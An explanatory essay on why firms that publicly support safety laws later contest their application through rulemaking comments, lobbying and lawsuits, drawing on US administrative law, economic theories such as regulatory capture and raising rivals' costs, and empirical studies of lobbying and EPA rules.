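# Why firms that lobby for safety regulation later fight its application

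## What does it mean to back a rule and then fight its application?

Some firms support a safety law and then fight how it is applied. Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, supported the 2009 statute that put tobacco under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as CSP Daily News reported at the time. In April 2015, Philip Morris USA sued the FDA over how the agency was applying that statute. Firms in chemicals, pharmaceuticals and finance have also supported laws whose application they later contested. This history has become more relevant since artificial intelligence developers began asking governments to regulate them.

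The application of a rule means everything that turns a law into duties for a particular firm: agency rules, guidance, deadlines, inspections, penalties and court rulings. Much of a law's cost to a firm depends on these steps, and the firm can contest every one. The steps described here are those of US federal law, and other countries and the US states have their own procedures.

### From statute to final rule

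A federal safety rule starts with a statute. Congress sets the aim, names an agency and usually authorises it to write the binding details, a process called rulemaking. Dudley (2021) points out in *Engaging in the Rulemaking Process* that people who want to influence policy often concentrate on Congress, although specialist agencies develop most of the details. While the bill is pending, a firm can lobby for wording it can accept or against the bill altogether.

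Congress leaves some of the gaps on purpose. Agencies have technical expertise, and Congress can still amend the statute or repeal a rule it dislikes, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) explains. Other gaps are unplanned. Vague language can result from a compromise, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018), and a statute may be silent on a case because nobody in Congress foresaw it. Gluck and Bressman (2013) asked 137 congressional staffers what makes statutes ambiguous. Of these, 99% said the need for consensus was a cause, 93% said the technical or complex nature of the issue was, and 77% said ignorance of the best answer was. These figures do not show how many gaps each cause explains, but the need for consensus matters for firms' behaviour. If Congress left a disputed point vague so that the bill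 could pass, a company and its critics may both have supported the bill while expecting different things from it.

Debit-card fees show how much money can depend on such a gap. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010, required the Federal Reserve to ensure that the fees banks earn on debit-card payments were reasonable, and left the method to the Fed. *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober 2020) describes what followed. Fed staff surveyed 131 banks about their costs and proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction, the median cost in the survey. Banks protested, Congress held hearings, and a bill to repeal the provision nearly passed the Senate. The final cap was about 21 cents, the 80th percentile of costs in the same survey. A bank could have sincerely endorsed "reasonable" fees and still had a lot of money at stake in the choice between 12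 and 21 cents.

Firms that know the process contact the agency before it publishes anything. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters examined the official files of 90 rules on toxic air pollution that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009. Before proposing a rule, the EPA logged an average of 84 informal contacts with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. The agency has reason to welcome these contacts, since industry holds the data on industrial processes that it needs. Staff also want a nearly finished text by the proposal stage, because a material change afterward can force the agency to take comments again.

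Meeting regulators early seems to benefit firms. Libgober tracked share prices in the minutes and hours after the Fed announced Dodd-Frank rules, and found that firms that had met Fed staff before a proposal outperformed their most similar competitors that had not. Firms that commented on the proposal had no comparable advantage when the final rule came out. Libgober considers it plausible, though speculative, that the meetings caused the gains.

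The public part of the process follows the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule, typically allows at least 30 days for comments, reviews them, and publishes a final rule with an explanation and its responses. Firms use their comments to ask for exemptions, different definitions, changes to a formula or more time. On the Dodd-Frank rules, Wells Fargo asked for 12 months to implement one proposal, and PlainsCapital Bank wanted the Fed to abandon another "in its entirety". Comments also matter for later lawsuits, because a party that does not raise an objection at this stage generally cannot raise it in court.

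In the EPA rules, industry filed about 81% of the comments, and 83% of the significant changes the EPA then made weakened the rule in some way. These figures look like strong evidence of influence, but Wagner and colleagues could not reliably separate large changes from small ones. The EPA also rejected about a third of the comments that sought to weaken a rule, though it rejected more than half of those that sought to strengthen one.

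Most agencies must also send their significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's budget office, once as a proposal and again before final publication. OIRA checks the cost-benefit analysis and whether the rule fits the president's policies, and outside groups can lobby it during this review. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 regulations and found that lobbying at this stage was associated with changes to the rules. Their summary in The Regulatory Review, *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020), adds that rules were likely to change significantly when only business groups lobbied. They found no similarly strong effect when only public interest groups lobbied, but there were only a handful of such cases.

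### After the rule is final

Bargaining continues after an agency publishes a final rule. A firm can petition the agency to reconsider, ask for a later compliance date, or sue and then settle. The EPA revised about 70% of the 90 air rules at least once after finalizing them. Wagner and colleagues quote a trade association's general counsel, from earlier interviews by the political scientist Cary Coglianese, on why associations file suits they do not mean to argue at once: "we go back to the agency and basically kind of renegotiate the regs." A trade association lobbies and sues for many firms in an industry, and its position may differ from any one member's. These talks are private, and groups that won a point during the comment period may not be present to defend it.

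Delay itself benefits the firm, which postpones compliance costs, continues a profitable practice for longer, and may see a friendlier Congress before the deadline. Wagner and colleagues cite a 1991 calculation about workplace safety standards, which court challenges delayed by two years on average. The savings from that delay alone could cover an association's legal fees.

Agencies also issue guidance, which explains how they read a statute or rule. The APA exempts guidance from the comment procedure, so an agency can produce it quickly. Courts may also be unable to review guidance that is not legally binding. A firm that sues over guidance therefore has to persuade a judge that the document is binding in practice, as Philip Morris tried to do in 2015. Otherwise, the firm can comment on a draft, if the agency releases one, or press the agency to revise the guidance.

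The agency then applies the rule to particular factories or products through inspections and penalties. The firm can dispute the facts or argue that the rule does not cover what it did, often first before the agency and then in court. It can also ask for leniency. Courts generally will not review an agency's decision not to bring an enforcement case, so outsiders have little recourse when a firm persuades the agency not to bring one.

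At any of these points the firm can return to Congress and ask it to amend the statute, overturn a rule through the fast-track procedure of the Congressional Review Act, or forbid the agency to spend money on developing or implementing a rule. A spending ban leaves the statute unchanged, so a firm can lobby for one while still describing itself as a supporter of the law.

### The grounds of a lawsuit

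Judicial review is a court's examination of whether an agency's rule or action is lawful. A firm seeking review must show that the agency's action is final and causes it a concrete injury. A rule that forces a company to change its conduct or risk serious penalties will often meet that test before the agency has penalised anyone. The default time limit for suing is six years, though many statutes set their own. *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Corner Post*, the six years run from the injury, not the date of the rule, so a company founded later can challenge an old regulation.

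A firm that challenges a rule in court usually relies on one or more of four grounds. If it wins, the court may cancel the rule, a remedy called vacatur. A court can also cancel one part of a rule and uphold another, as happened in the Philip Morris case, according to The National Law Review.

- **The agency exceeded the statute.** An agency has only the powers that Congress gave it. From 1984 to 2024, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*, and judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. On issues of great economic and political significance the agency must also point to clear authorisation from Congress.
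- **The agency skipped a required procedure.** It may have issued a binding rule without inviting comments, for instance, or published a final rule so different from the proposal that nobody had a fair chance to object.
- **The agency reasoned badly.** The legal phrase is "arbitrary and capricious". Judges are not supposed to substitute their own policy for the agency's, but they can reject a rule if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem, contradicted its own evidence or failed to answer a significant comment.
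- **The agency breached the constitution.** A company may argue, for example, that a labelling rule violates its freedom of speech.

Adding another ground costs little once a suit is under way. Philip Morris USA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2015) pleaded all four.

The end of *Chevron* appears to have improved challengers' odds, though it is hard to say by how much. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026), a study for the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, covers 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Courts accepted the agency's reading of the statute in 52 of them, or 57%. Earlier studies put the figure under *Chevron* above 70%, but they covered different disputes, and agencies may since have changed which readings they defend.

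Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in which the court decided that Congress had meant to give them discretion, but only 4 of the 19 in which it found the statute unambiguous. The wording Congress chose therefore strongly affects whether a later challenge succeeds.

Public interest groups also use the courts. Judges can order an agency to act when it has missed a deadline, and the EPA issued 66 of the 90 air rules under such orders. Wagner and colleagues expect that public interest groups brought most or all of the suits that led to those orders.

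### What counts as the pattern

A large regulated company has so many chances to contest how a law is applied that it will probably contest something under almost any law that affects it, including laws it likes. A loose definition would therefore include nearly every such company. The strict definition has three conditions: the same firm or association must both support and contest the law, both acts must concern the same law, and the support must be on public record, such as in a press statement, testimony or a letter to legislators. A parent company and its subsidiary count as one firm, since otherwise Altria's statement and Philip Morris USA's lawsuit would be treated as the acts of two unrelated firms.

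A firm can back a rule with reservations, as Altria did when it called the tobacco bill "not perfect". Submitting a comment that asks the agency to clarify a definition is ordinary participation, but a firm fights the rule's application when it tries to weaken, postpone or cancel a duty under the law, whether or not the dispute reaches a court.

People often confuse backing a rule and then fighting its application with other situations, such as when the company that sues is a rival of the one that supported the law. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard were co-plaintiffs with Philip Morris in 2015, but the endorsement of the statute by Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, does not show that those two rivals were inconsistent. That would require evidence that each of them had supported the statute too.

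Suits by trade associations are harder to classify. An association that endorsed a law and then sued over its application fits the definition. If only one of its members had endorsed the law, the suit does not show that the member changed sides. The member may have argued against suing or been glad to let the association sue in its place, and the court papers may not show which.

A company that has called for regulation in general, but never endorsed the law in dispute, has backed the rule only in the loosest sense. An executive who tells a newspaper that the industry needs sensible rules has not accepted any particular duty, deadline or penalty. Critics may fairly ask which rules the executive would support, but if the company later sues over the law, it is not going back on a commitment to that law, because it never made one.

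The cases that meet the definition have three possible explanations, and a lawsuit alone is not enough evidence to tell them apart.

One explanation is **hypocrisy**. The firm never wanted the law to constrain it, as its conduct during application shows, and supported the bill for some other benefit, such as a better reputation or a say in the negotiations.

**Bad drafting.** The firm wanted the law to work, but Congress or the agency wrote something unclear, unworkable or broader than its purpose required. The firm objects to the defect and would accept a corrected version.

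A firm and its regulator can both accept a law and still reasonably disagree about what an open-ended term means or how much cost a given reduction in risk justifies. When the statute doesn't settle such a question, comments, negotiation and litigation are the ordinary ways to do so.

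## Why would a firm ask to be regulated?

A firm that fights a law it supported may or may not be a hypocrite, depending on what it wanted from the law. Economists and political scientists have proposed several motives, and a firm can have more than one. Most of these motives could lead a firm to support a bill and later contest its application without changing its mind.

### Regulation for the industry's benefit

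The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated ...". People now call this idea regulatory capture, but Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article.

Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, limits on new competitors, measures that weaken substitute products or promote complementary ones, and price-fixing. Cash attracts new firms that share it, so Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

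A rule with a public purpose can also protect an industry. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, and damage to roads was a real concern. But Texas and Louisiana set a limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Road damage cannot explain why the limit was twice as high for trucks that served one station, which did not compete with the railway.

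Even a powerful industry does not get exactly the regulation it wants. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, official procedures cause delay, and people outside the industry get a say. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. On this account, a large firm that sought regulation for its own benefit would later defend the parts that keep competitors out and fight the concessions to everyone else.

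Stigler's general claim is too strong. An essay in ProMarket, written fifty years after his article, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Stigler treated burdensome regulation as exceptional, yet Congress has passed major laws that most employers opposed, including the Social Security Act of 1935. His theory also treats an industry largely as a unit, but firms in the same industry often disagree about a bill.

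### Raising rivals' costs

One reason a firm might ask to be regulated is that a rule can cost it money and still leave it better off, if the rule burdens its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares it with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss in the hope of driving competitors out. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to take such losses. Competitors with higher costs produce less, so the firm can raise its price or sell more right away, and it can profit even if no competitor closes.

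The strategy pays if, at the firm's current output, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost does. The price rises further when customers are slow to cut their purchases. Salop and Scheffman mention mandatory product standards as a case where the large firm may exclude competitors at almost no cost to itself.

Suppose a large firm earns a profit of 100 a year and four small rivals earn 5 each. A new safety law costs every firm 8. Each small rival would lose 3 a year, so all four close, and the large firm picks up 12 of the 20 they used to earn. Its profit rises to 100 − 8 + 12 = 104, so it supports the law. The agency then adds a clause that costs the large firm 6 more and removes no rival.

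| Situation | Large firm's profit |
|---|---|
| No law | 100 |
| Law as passed | 104 |
| Law with the agency's extra clause | 98 |
| Law with an exemption for small firms | 92 |

The large firm supports the law and fights the clause to get the highest profit. It would fight a much cheaper clause too. A clause costing 2 would leave it with 102, which is more than it earned before the law but less than the 104 it would earn under the law without the clause.

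If the firm had been certain that the agency would add the clause, it would have opposed the bill, because its profit would have fallen from 100 to 98. If it was unsure, supporting the bill was a gamble with an expected profit of 104 − 6*p*, where *p* is the probability of the clause. This is above 100 as long as *p* is below two-thirds, so the bill becomes more attractive as the firm's chances of defeating the clause later improve.

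The last row of the table shows a different dispute, in which the agency exempts small firms. The rivals survive and the large firm pays its 8. The exemption costs it 12 compared with the law as passed, twice as much as the clause does. A firm that wants to burden its rivals should therefore object when an agency is lenient with them, as well as when it is strict with the firm itself. However, opposing an exemption does not prove this motive, because a small firm's product may be just as dangerous as a large firm's.

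The law in the example imposes a fixed cost, which is the same however much a firm produces. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that early models of the strategy concerned variable costs, which rise with output. The distinction matters for safety rules because a small firm may need much the same tests and paperwork as a large one.

### Allies with different reasons

Firms seldom campaign for a safety law without allies. The theory in Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) takes its name from two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down the legal competition. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability, and was surprised that industry representatives sometimes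 feared the council would succeed in removing costly rules.

The alliance helps both sides because the moral supporters give the law a public justification and the commercial supporters contribute money and organisation. But they may agree only on the statute itself. To extend Yandle's example, a Baptist would probably welcome a police campaign against illegal Sunday liquor sales, and a bootlegger would resist it. A firm that supports a safety law alongside consumer groups can likewise disagree with them once an agency decides what the law requires of that firm.

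Firms may also turn against rules that once suited them. According to Yandle, they generally seek regulations that fit the prices and production methods they expect, and these can change. The regulation that protected AT&T's telephone monopoly also kept the company out of other fields. When microwave, computer and satellite technology made those fields more promising than telephone service, the protection became less valuable to AT&T. A firm in that position has a new reason to oppose the rule, so its opposition is weak evidence of whether its earlier support was sincere.

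### Accepting a law that will pass anyway

A firm may also support a law it does not want because it expects that law, or a worse one, to pass anyway, which is known as strategic accommodation. *Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson 2002) warns that a group's public position often reflects what it thinks it can get, which may be far from what it wants. The paper's main case is the Social Security Act, which created a national system of old-age insurance and federally regulated state unemployment insurance.

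Few employers wanted the bill. Marion Folsom, an Eastman Kodak executive who advised the government on it, estimated that about 5% favoured anything like it. Henry Harriman, the president of the Chamber of Commerce, thought that some legislation was inevitable and that business should concentrate on making it acceptable. In October 1934, Robert Lund, the chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers, privately told other employers that the disposition of a group of business leaders advising the Commerce Department was "to support something which they themselves don't believe in."

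A firm that supports a law for this reason has an incentive to weaken it. In the Social Security debate, business representatives typically expressed vague support for the idea and then attacked the "details", asked for delay or proposed splitting up the bill. Edwin Witte, the Act's chief architect, believed they were trying to defeat all or most of it. After the Second World War, when the political climate seemed to be turning against the programme, the Chamber of Commerce proposed changes that Hacker and Pierson think would have crippled it. They take this as evidence that the Chamber's earlier acceptance was partly strategic.

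Firms that at first only accommodate a law can also come to support it. In a 1939 *Fortune* survey, only 17.3% of executives wanted to repeal Social Security, although just 24.3% wanted to keep it as it was. Employers later found that they could count the public pension toward the pensions they had promised their own workers, and some then favoured higher public benefits. A firm's support years after a law passes is therefore poor evidence of what it wanted when Congress was debating the law.

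Hacker and Pierson describe a different reading of the same history by the political scientist Peter Swenson, in which reformers expected the Social Security Act to benefit some employers because its taxes would fall harder on competitors that offered no pensions. That would make the Act partly a case of raising rivals' costs. Hacker and Pierson reply that there is little direct evidence that reformers planned on this, and that private plans outside the railways probably covered no more than 5% of the civilian workforce. Their reply seems persuasive about why the Act passed, but it doesn't rule out that the few employers with plans had the motive Swenson describes.

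### Uniform rules, lawsuits and public trust

A company that sells across the country may prefer one national rule to many state rules. It would then need preemption, which means that the national law overrides state laws. The company might accept fairly strict national duties while fighting any state that adds its own, and it might drop its support for the national law if the final version let states go further.

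The evidence that firms seek regulation to get uniform rules is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), describes a widely held view that multinational companies support climate regulation to make different countries' policies compatible, but argues that these companies can also gain from the differences. In the early twentieth century, American employers often preferred to deal with the states rather than the federal government. Hacker and Pierson show that state governments kept social legislation weak for fear of driving business elsewhere, and that employers fought national labour laws that might invite further federal intervention. Whether a firm wants a national rule probably depends on how strict the state rules are, or soon will be.

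Employers supported workmen's compensation mainly because it protected them from injury lawsuits, which were expensive and unpredictable. Under workmen's compensation, injured employees receive set payments without having to win a case in court. In a 1910 National Association of Manufacturers survey of 25,000 employers, 95% favoured automatic compensation, and state laws spread rapidly from that year. Employers with this motive would probably defend the limit on lawsuits and contest changes that raise the payments or let injured workers sue again.

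Other firms want **public trust**. If customers doubt a company's own assurances, a regulator's approval may be worth paying for. The company would then want to protect the agency's reputation, but it would have reason to fight a warning label or a published finding that made its product look dangerous. It might prefer to do so through a trade association or in private meetings. A company that only wants credit for asking to be regulated gets most of the benefit when it announces its support, and after that the law's application is mainly a burden.

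Finally, managers may be **sincerely concerned** about the harm their products do. A firm that spends heavily on safety can lose customers to cheaper rivals, so its managers may want a law that makes every firm do the same. They can still object to how an agency applies that law. But if they care about the law's purpose, they should be willing to bear costs that reduce the harm, and when they oppose a requirement, they should be able to propose another that protects people about as well.

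### What studies of lobbying found

Two sets of researchers have tested whether firms support regulation that hurts their competitors. Kennard studied the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let firms trade permits. It passed the House of Representatives but stalled in the Senate. The aluminium producer Alcoa, which had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power, supported the bill. Its competitor Noranda, whose only smelter depended on a utility that burned mostly coal, lobbied against it and threatened to move to Mexico.

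Kennard's model explains when a firm in Alcoa's position would gain. Two firms sell the same product, and regulation of strictness *r* adds *r*/*F* to a firm's cost per unit, where *F* measures how well prepared the firm is. Firm 1's profit works out as

(α + *r*γ)² / 9, where γ = 1/*F*₂ − 2/*F*₁

and α reflects the size of the market. Stricter regulation raises this profit only if γ is positive, which requires *F*₁ to be more than twice *F*₂. In other words, the rule must add more than twice as much to the competitor's unit cost as to the firm's own. A slight advantage is not enough, because the firm's own extra costs outweigh the sales it takes from its competitor.

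To test the idea, Kennard identified firms that had both disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. The data covered 8,216 publicly traded US firms, but because of missing data, one analysis used 2,722 observations and the other 531. Kennard estimated competitors' costs by the share of them in areas that relied heavily on coal power or had coal reserves. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure was associated with an increase of about 70% in the probability of supportive lobbying, relative to the base rate. Whether the firm itself was in a high-cost area made no statistically significant difference.

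These results fit the theory, though they are correlations, and location is a rough guide to costs. Share price changes after the House vote also fit the theory. Manufacturers' shares did worse than expected on average, but in many industries a minority of firms did better.

Firms do not always know in advance whether a regulation will burden them more than their competitors. Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, opposed a renewable energy standard that the state's voters approved in 2004. It then found that the standard was a much heavier burden on its main competitors, which ran older gas plants, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter one.

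Macedoni and Weinberger looked beyond climate policy. As they summarize in ProMarket, they used machine learning to sort more than 20,000 lobbying disclosures by whether the firm wanted stricter regulation. Among firms with similar amounts of capital, those at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter regulation than those at the 25th. The relationship was strongest in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mostly fixed. Firms with a lot of physical capital, such as chemical plants that would be expensive to refit, tended to oppose regulation.

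Macedoni and Weinberger also tested three other motives: shaping the rules, signalling quality and improving the firm's reputation. Each was sometimes associated with support, but the effect of size remained after accounting for all three. They measured these motives indirectly, using lobbying spending, research intensity, and environmental and social ratings. The motives could still matter for a particular firm.

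The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a draft of *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2024) estimated a much weaker relationship. Their preferred analysis implies that a doubling of sales went with only about 0.1 percentage points more support. One of the draft's two algorithms labelled 33,203 reports as supporting stricter regulation and 1,086 as opposing it, or 97% support. Among the reports that the researchers classified by hand, 1,434 supported it and 387 opposed it, or 79% support. The algorithm may have counted some neutral reports as support.

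The disclosures, which firms or their lobbyists fill in themselves, may also overstate how much firms want to be regulated. In the draft, ExxonMobil lobbied for stricter regulation in every case where the researchers could determine its position, but Kennard describes the company as denying the threat of climate change until 2014. Both accounts can be true if ExxonMobil rarely wrote its opposition into its disclosures.

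Neither project studied what the supportive firms did during rulemaking or in court, and the climate bill never became law. The projects help explain why firms support regulation, but they do not test whether the same motive leads firms to contest it afterward.

### When profit and sincerity coincide

A firm that stands to gain from a safety law may still be sincerely concerned about safety. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that rules with real benefits for health or safety can still favour large firms. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and established companies can bear the cost far more easily than small innovators. An executive at a large drug company could believe that patients need this protection and also know that it keeps competitors out.

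The order of events doesn't establish a firm's motive either. Alcoa's hydroelectric contracts gave it an advantage under the climate bill, but it could have signed them because the power was cheap, because it expected regulation or because its managers worried about the climate. In each case it would have had the same commercial reason to support the bill.

Evidence about a firm's motives is more useful when profit and concern for safety would lead it to different choices. In the invented example, suppose the legislature could protect the public equally well with a law that left the small rivals in business, perhaps by paying for their safety tests. Profit could not easily explain the large firm's support for this law, under which it would earn 92. If the firm supported only the version that closed its rivals, its concern for safety would look doubtful.

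Timing is also evidence of a firm's motive. A firm that asks for a law before anyone else is pressing for one is less likely to be accommodating a law it sees as inevitable, although it may still hope to burden its rivals. If a firm drops its support once the threat of a stricter law is gone, accommodation is the better explanation.

Private statements can reveal more than either, since a firm has less reason to present itself well in them, but they are hard to find. Lund told the employers in 1934 that he would not want his remarks repeated.

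## Why does the fight move to the period after a law passes?

A safety statute can attract wide support because it states an aim that few people oppose and leaves an agency to settle most of the costs. Hye Young You's *Three Essays on Lobbying* (2014) gives the example of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which aims to give workers "safe" conditions "so far as possible". The agency had to define both terms. When Congress settles the details itself, firms have less to fight over later. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act, for example, contained a detailed formula for the price of domestic crude oil, so the agency that applied it had little discretion.

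Rulemaking divides a law's costs among many clauses, and one clause may matter far more to a single firm than to anyone else. Suppose a clause costs a manufacturer $50 million a year and brings ten million consumers a benefit worth $6 each. Together the consumers gain more than the manufacturer loses, but none of them will read a technical proposal or hire a lawyer for $6. While Congress debates the bill, legislators and campaigners may speak for these consumers and reporters may cover the argument, but a single clause in a later rule seldom gets that attention.

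In 1980, the political scientist James Q. Wilson similarly predicted that regulators would be most at risk of capture when a policy's costs fall on a few firms and its benefits are spread across the population, unless someone takes up the public's cause. Wagner and colleagues draw on this prediction in their study of air pollution rules.

### Lobbying after the final vote

Ex post lobbying is lobbying on a law after it has passed, aimed at how agencies carry it out. Hye Young You measured it with the reports that US lobbyists must file, which list the issues they worked on and often name specific bills. Of 633,731 reports filed between 1998 and 2012, the study used those that named any of 174 contested bills from 2001 to 2010 that became law, which produced 76,641 matches between a report and a bill.

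Where the timing was clear, 43.6% of this lobbying came after Congress's final vote. Lobbying reports give only the period covered, so a firm that lobbied in the same quarter as the vote may have done so before or after it. When You counted all such cases as lobbying before the vote, the share after the vote fell to 37.3%. Firms also spent about as much on each issue after the vote as before it, roughly $50,000 per report.

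You explains the pattern by distinguishing two kinds of benefit. A whole industry gets some benefits as soon as the bill passes, as it would from a tariff. Other benefits go only to the firms that win them while an agency is working out the details. In a simple model, a firm's gain is

βαΠ + (1 − β)*P*Π − the cost of lobbying

where Π is the total benefit the law creates and β is the share that reaches the industry automatically. The firm's share of the market is α, and *P* is the fraction of the remaining benefits that it wins by lobbying after passage.

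A firm receives the first term even if it did nothing to help pass the bill, so smaller firms tend to leave that work to the largest. It receives the second term only if it lobbies after the bill passes, in competition with other firms. More firms should therefore lobby at that stage, especially when β is low because the law leaves a lot open. Former allies may also become opponents. CME Group and IntercontinentalExchange, two large derivatives trading companies, both opposed the Dodd-Frank Act, but after it passed they fought each other over the details of a rule on position limits.

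Some of the data fit this account well. Of 205 reports that named a tax law passed by the 2005–2006 Congress, 171 concerned lobbying after passage. None of the 25 that named a law on nuclear cooperation with India did. Dodd-Frank required agencies to write 398 rules, and small and medium-sized firms filed 51% of their reports on the law after passage, compared with 40% for larger firms. New firms can join the lobbying after a law passes, but the larger firms, which had lobbied heavily on the Dodd-Frank bill, kept lobbying. They filed so many more reports overall that they still accounted for about nine times as many of the later ones as small and medium-sized firms did.

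The study provides limited evidence about firms that change sides because the reports seldom show what a firm wanted. A company trying to weaken a duty looks the same as one asking for a clarification or defending the rule. The totals also don't show how many of the firms that lobbied after passage had supported the bill.

Some of the later lobbying may also have concerned the next bill. Congress renews spending bills every year, and a lobbyist might name last year's bill while working on this year's. Hye Young You found similar timing for laws that Congress does not renew annually, so this probably explains only a small part of the pattern.

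It is less clear that rulemaking was the main target. About 49% of lobbying directed at agencies came after passage, but so did about 44% of lobbying directed at Congress. Hye Young You suggests that firms were using legislators to pressure regulators. This does happen. An electrical workers' union, for example, lobbied Congress to delay air pollution rules that it expected to eliminate jobs. But some firms may have wanted Congress to amend the law.

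### Who follows a law into the agency

Wagner and colleagues' study of 90 air pollution rules shows who still takes part after Congress passes a law. Major newspapers covered only 12 of the rules, in 32 articles over 19 years. In the same period, they ran 485 general articles about toxic air pollution from large industrial sites. Readers and editors were evidently interested in the problem but rarely heard about the rules meant to solve it. About 60% of the coverage of individual rules appeared after the comment period had closed.

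The EPA spent almost four years, on average, preparing each proposal, and industry built up its large lead in informal contacts during that time. Even state governments had only nine per rule, about a tenth as many as industry. The EPA itself began more than a third of the informal written exchanges.

Public interest groups were more active once a proposal was public, but they commented on only 48% of the rules, while industry commented on all of them. The average rule drew 35 comments from industry and 2.4 from public interest groups. The EPA then made about 13 significant changes to each rule. Fewer than a fifth of the changes concerned deadlines or paperwork, so most affected what the rule required or whom it covered. The EPA tended to weaken a rule in more places when industry filed more comments on it, with a correlation of 0.56.

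Cost seems to have drawn industry's attention. Firms commented significantly more on rules that cost society over $100 million a year, while public interest groups did not. Those groups commented more on rules that newspapers covered, averaging 9.7 comments per rule against 1.4 for the rest. Most of the articles came late, so the groups' activity may have attracted the press rather than the reverse.

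Public interest groups used the courts to make the EPA issue overdue rules, but this may have backfired. Wagner and colleagues point out that an agency in a hurry depends even more on the firms that hold the technical information.

None of this proves that industry's participation made the rules worse. A firm that persuades the EPA to drop an unworkable requirement has improved the rule, but the change would be counted as weakening it. The counts are also imprecise. The students who classified the changes often disagreed, particularly about changes that favoured public interest groups, and the study assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry.

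The court decisions are more direct evidence, although there are few of them. Courts ruled on six of the rules, and environmental groups won challenges to five. In those cases, at least, the EPA seems to have given industry more than the statute allowed.

In Libgober's study of Federal Reserve rules, firms that met Fed staff early outperformed similar competitors. A change that helped every bank equally would not explain that difference, so the result fits You's idea that firms compete for private benefits after a law passes. However, the firms that sought meetings may have differed from their competitors in other ways.

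### What a lawsuit is worth

A firm that fails to get a clause removed during rulemaking can sue, and delay alone may justify the expense. Suppose a lawsuit over the invented clause, which costs a manufacturer $50 million a year, would cost $5 million. If the suit has a one-in-five chance of delaying the clause by a year, it saves the firm an expected $10 million (0.2 × $50 million). That leaves an expected gain of $5 million after legal costs, even if the firm has no chance of winning.

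More generally, the delay pays for the suit when

*p* × *C* × *t* > *L*

where *p* is the probability of a delay, *C* is the yearly cost of the clause, *t* is the length of the delay in years and *L* is the cost of the suit. In the example, the firm breaks even if the probability of delay is only one in ten. Any chance that the court will cancel the clause makes the suit more attractive, since the firm would then save $50 million every year.

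The result depends on the kind of cost and on who pays for the suit, as these variations on the invented example show. They all assume a one-in-five chance of a one-year delay.

| Situation | Expected value of delay | Cost of suit | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, $50 million every year | $10 million | $5 million | +$5 million |
| One firm, a single investment of $50 million | $0.8 million | $5 million | −$4.2 million |
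| One of ten firms, $5 million every year each, suing alone | $1 million | $5 million | −$4 million |
| The same ten firms, suing together | $10 million | $5 million | +$5 million |

In the second row, the firm must make the investment eventually, so a one-year delay saves only the interest, which is $4 million at 8%. In the 1991 calculation about workplace safety standards, which also counted only interest at 8%, a two-year delay saved $320,000, enough to pay lawyers up to $640 an hour. The last two rows show why a trade association may sue over a clause that no single member would challenge.

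The calculation is the same for a firm that supported the statute, as long as the suit does not endanger the parts of the law it gains from. The main difference is that suing can hurt the supporter's reputation, and if it would lose more than $5 million in goodwill, it should accept the clause.

A lawsuit can delay a rule for years, which gives regulators a reason to settle. Groups that stay out of the lawsuit can lose in such a settlement. Wagner and colleagues describe an example from Coglianese's earlier research, the EPA's rule on wood preserving. The rule drew comments from 267 individuals and groups, but only three groups took part in the court case. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had been very active during the rulemaking but stayed out of the litigation, which then undercut positions they had won.

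### How often firms sue

For years, many officials and scholars repeated a poorly supported claim that people challenged 80% of EPA rules in court. They believed that most costly rules ended up there, as one might expect if suing is such a good investment. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) traced the 80% figure to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the EPA. EPA staff confirmed that the figure was not based on systematic analysis. Someone had compared a rough estimate of the number of rules on the agency's agenda with a similar estimate of the number of lawsuits.

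Coglianese found that the EPA issued 1,568 rules from 1987 to 1991, excluding corrections and technical amendments, and faced 411 suits in the federal appeals courts, where challenges to its rules belong. The number of suits was 26% of the number of rules, or 19% with a broader count of rules from the president's budget office.

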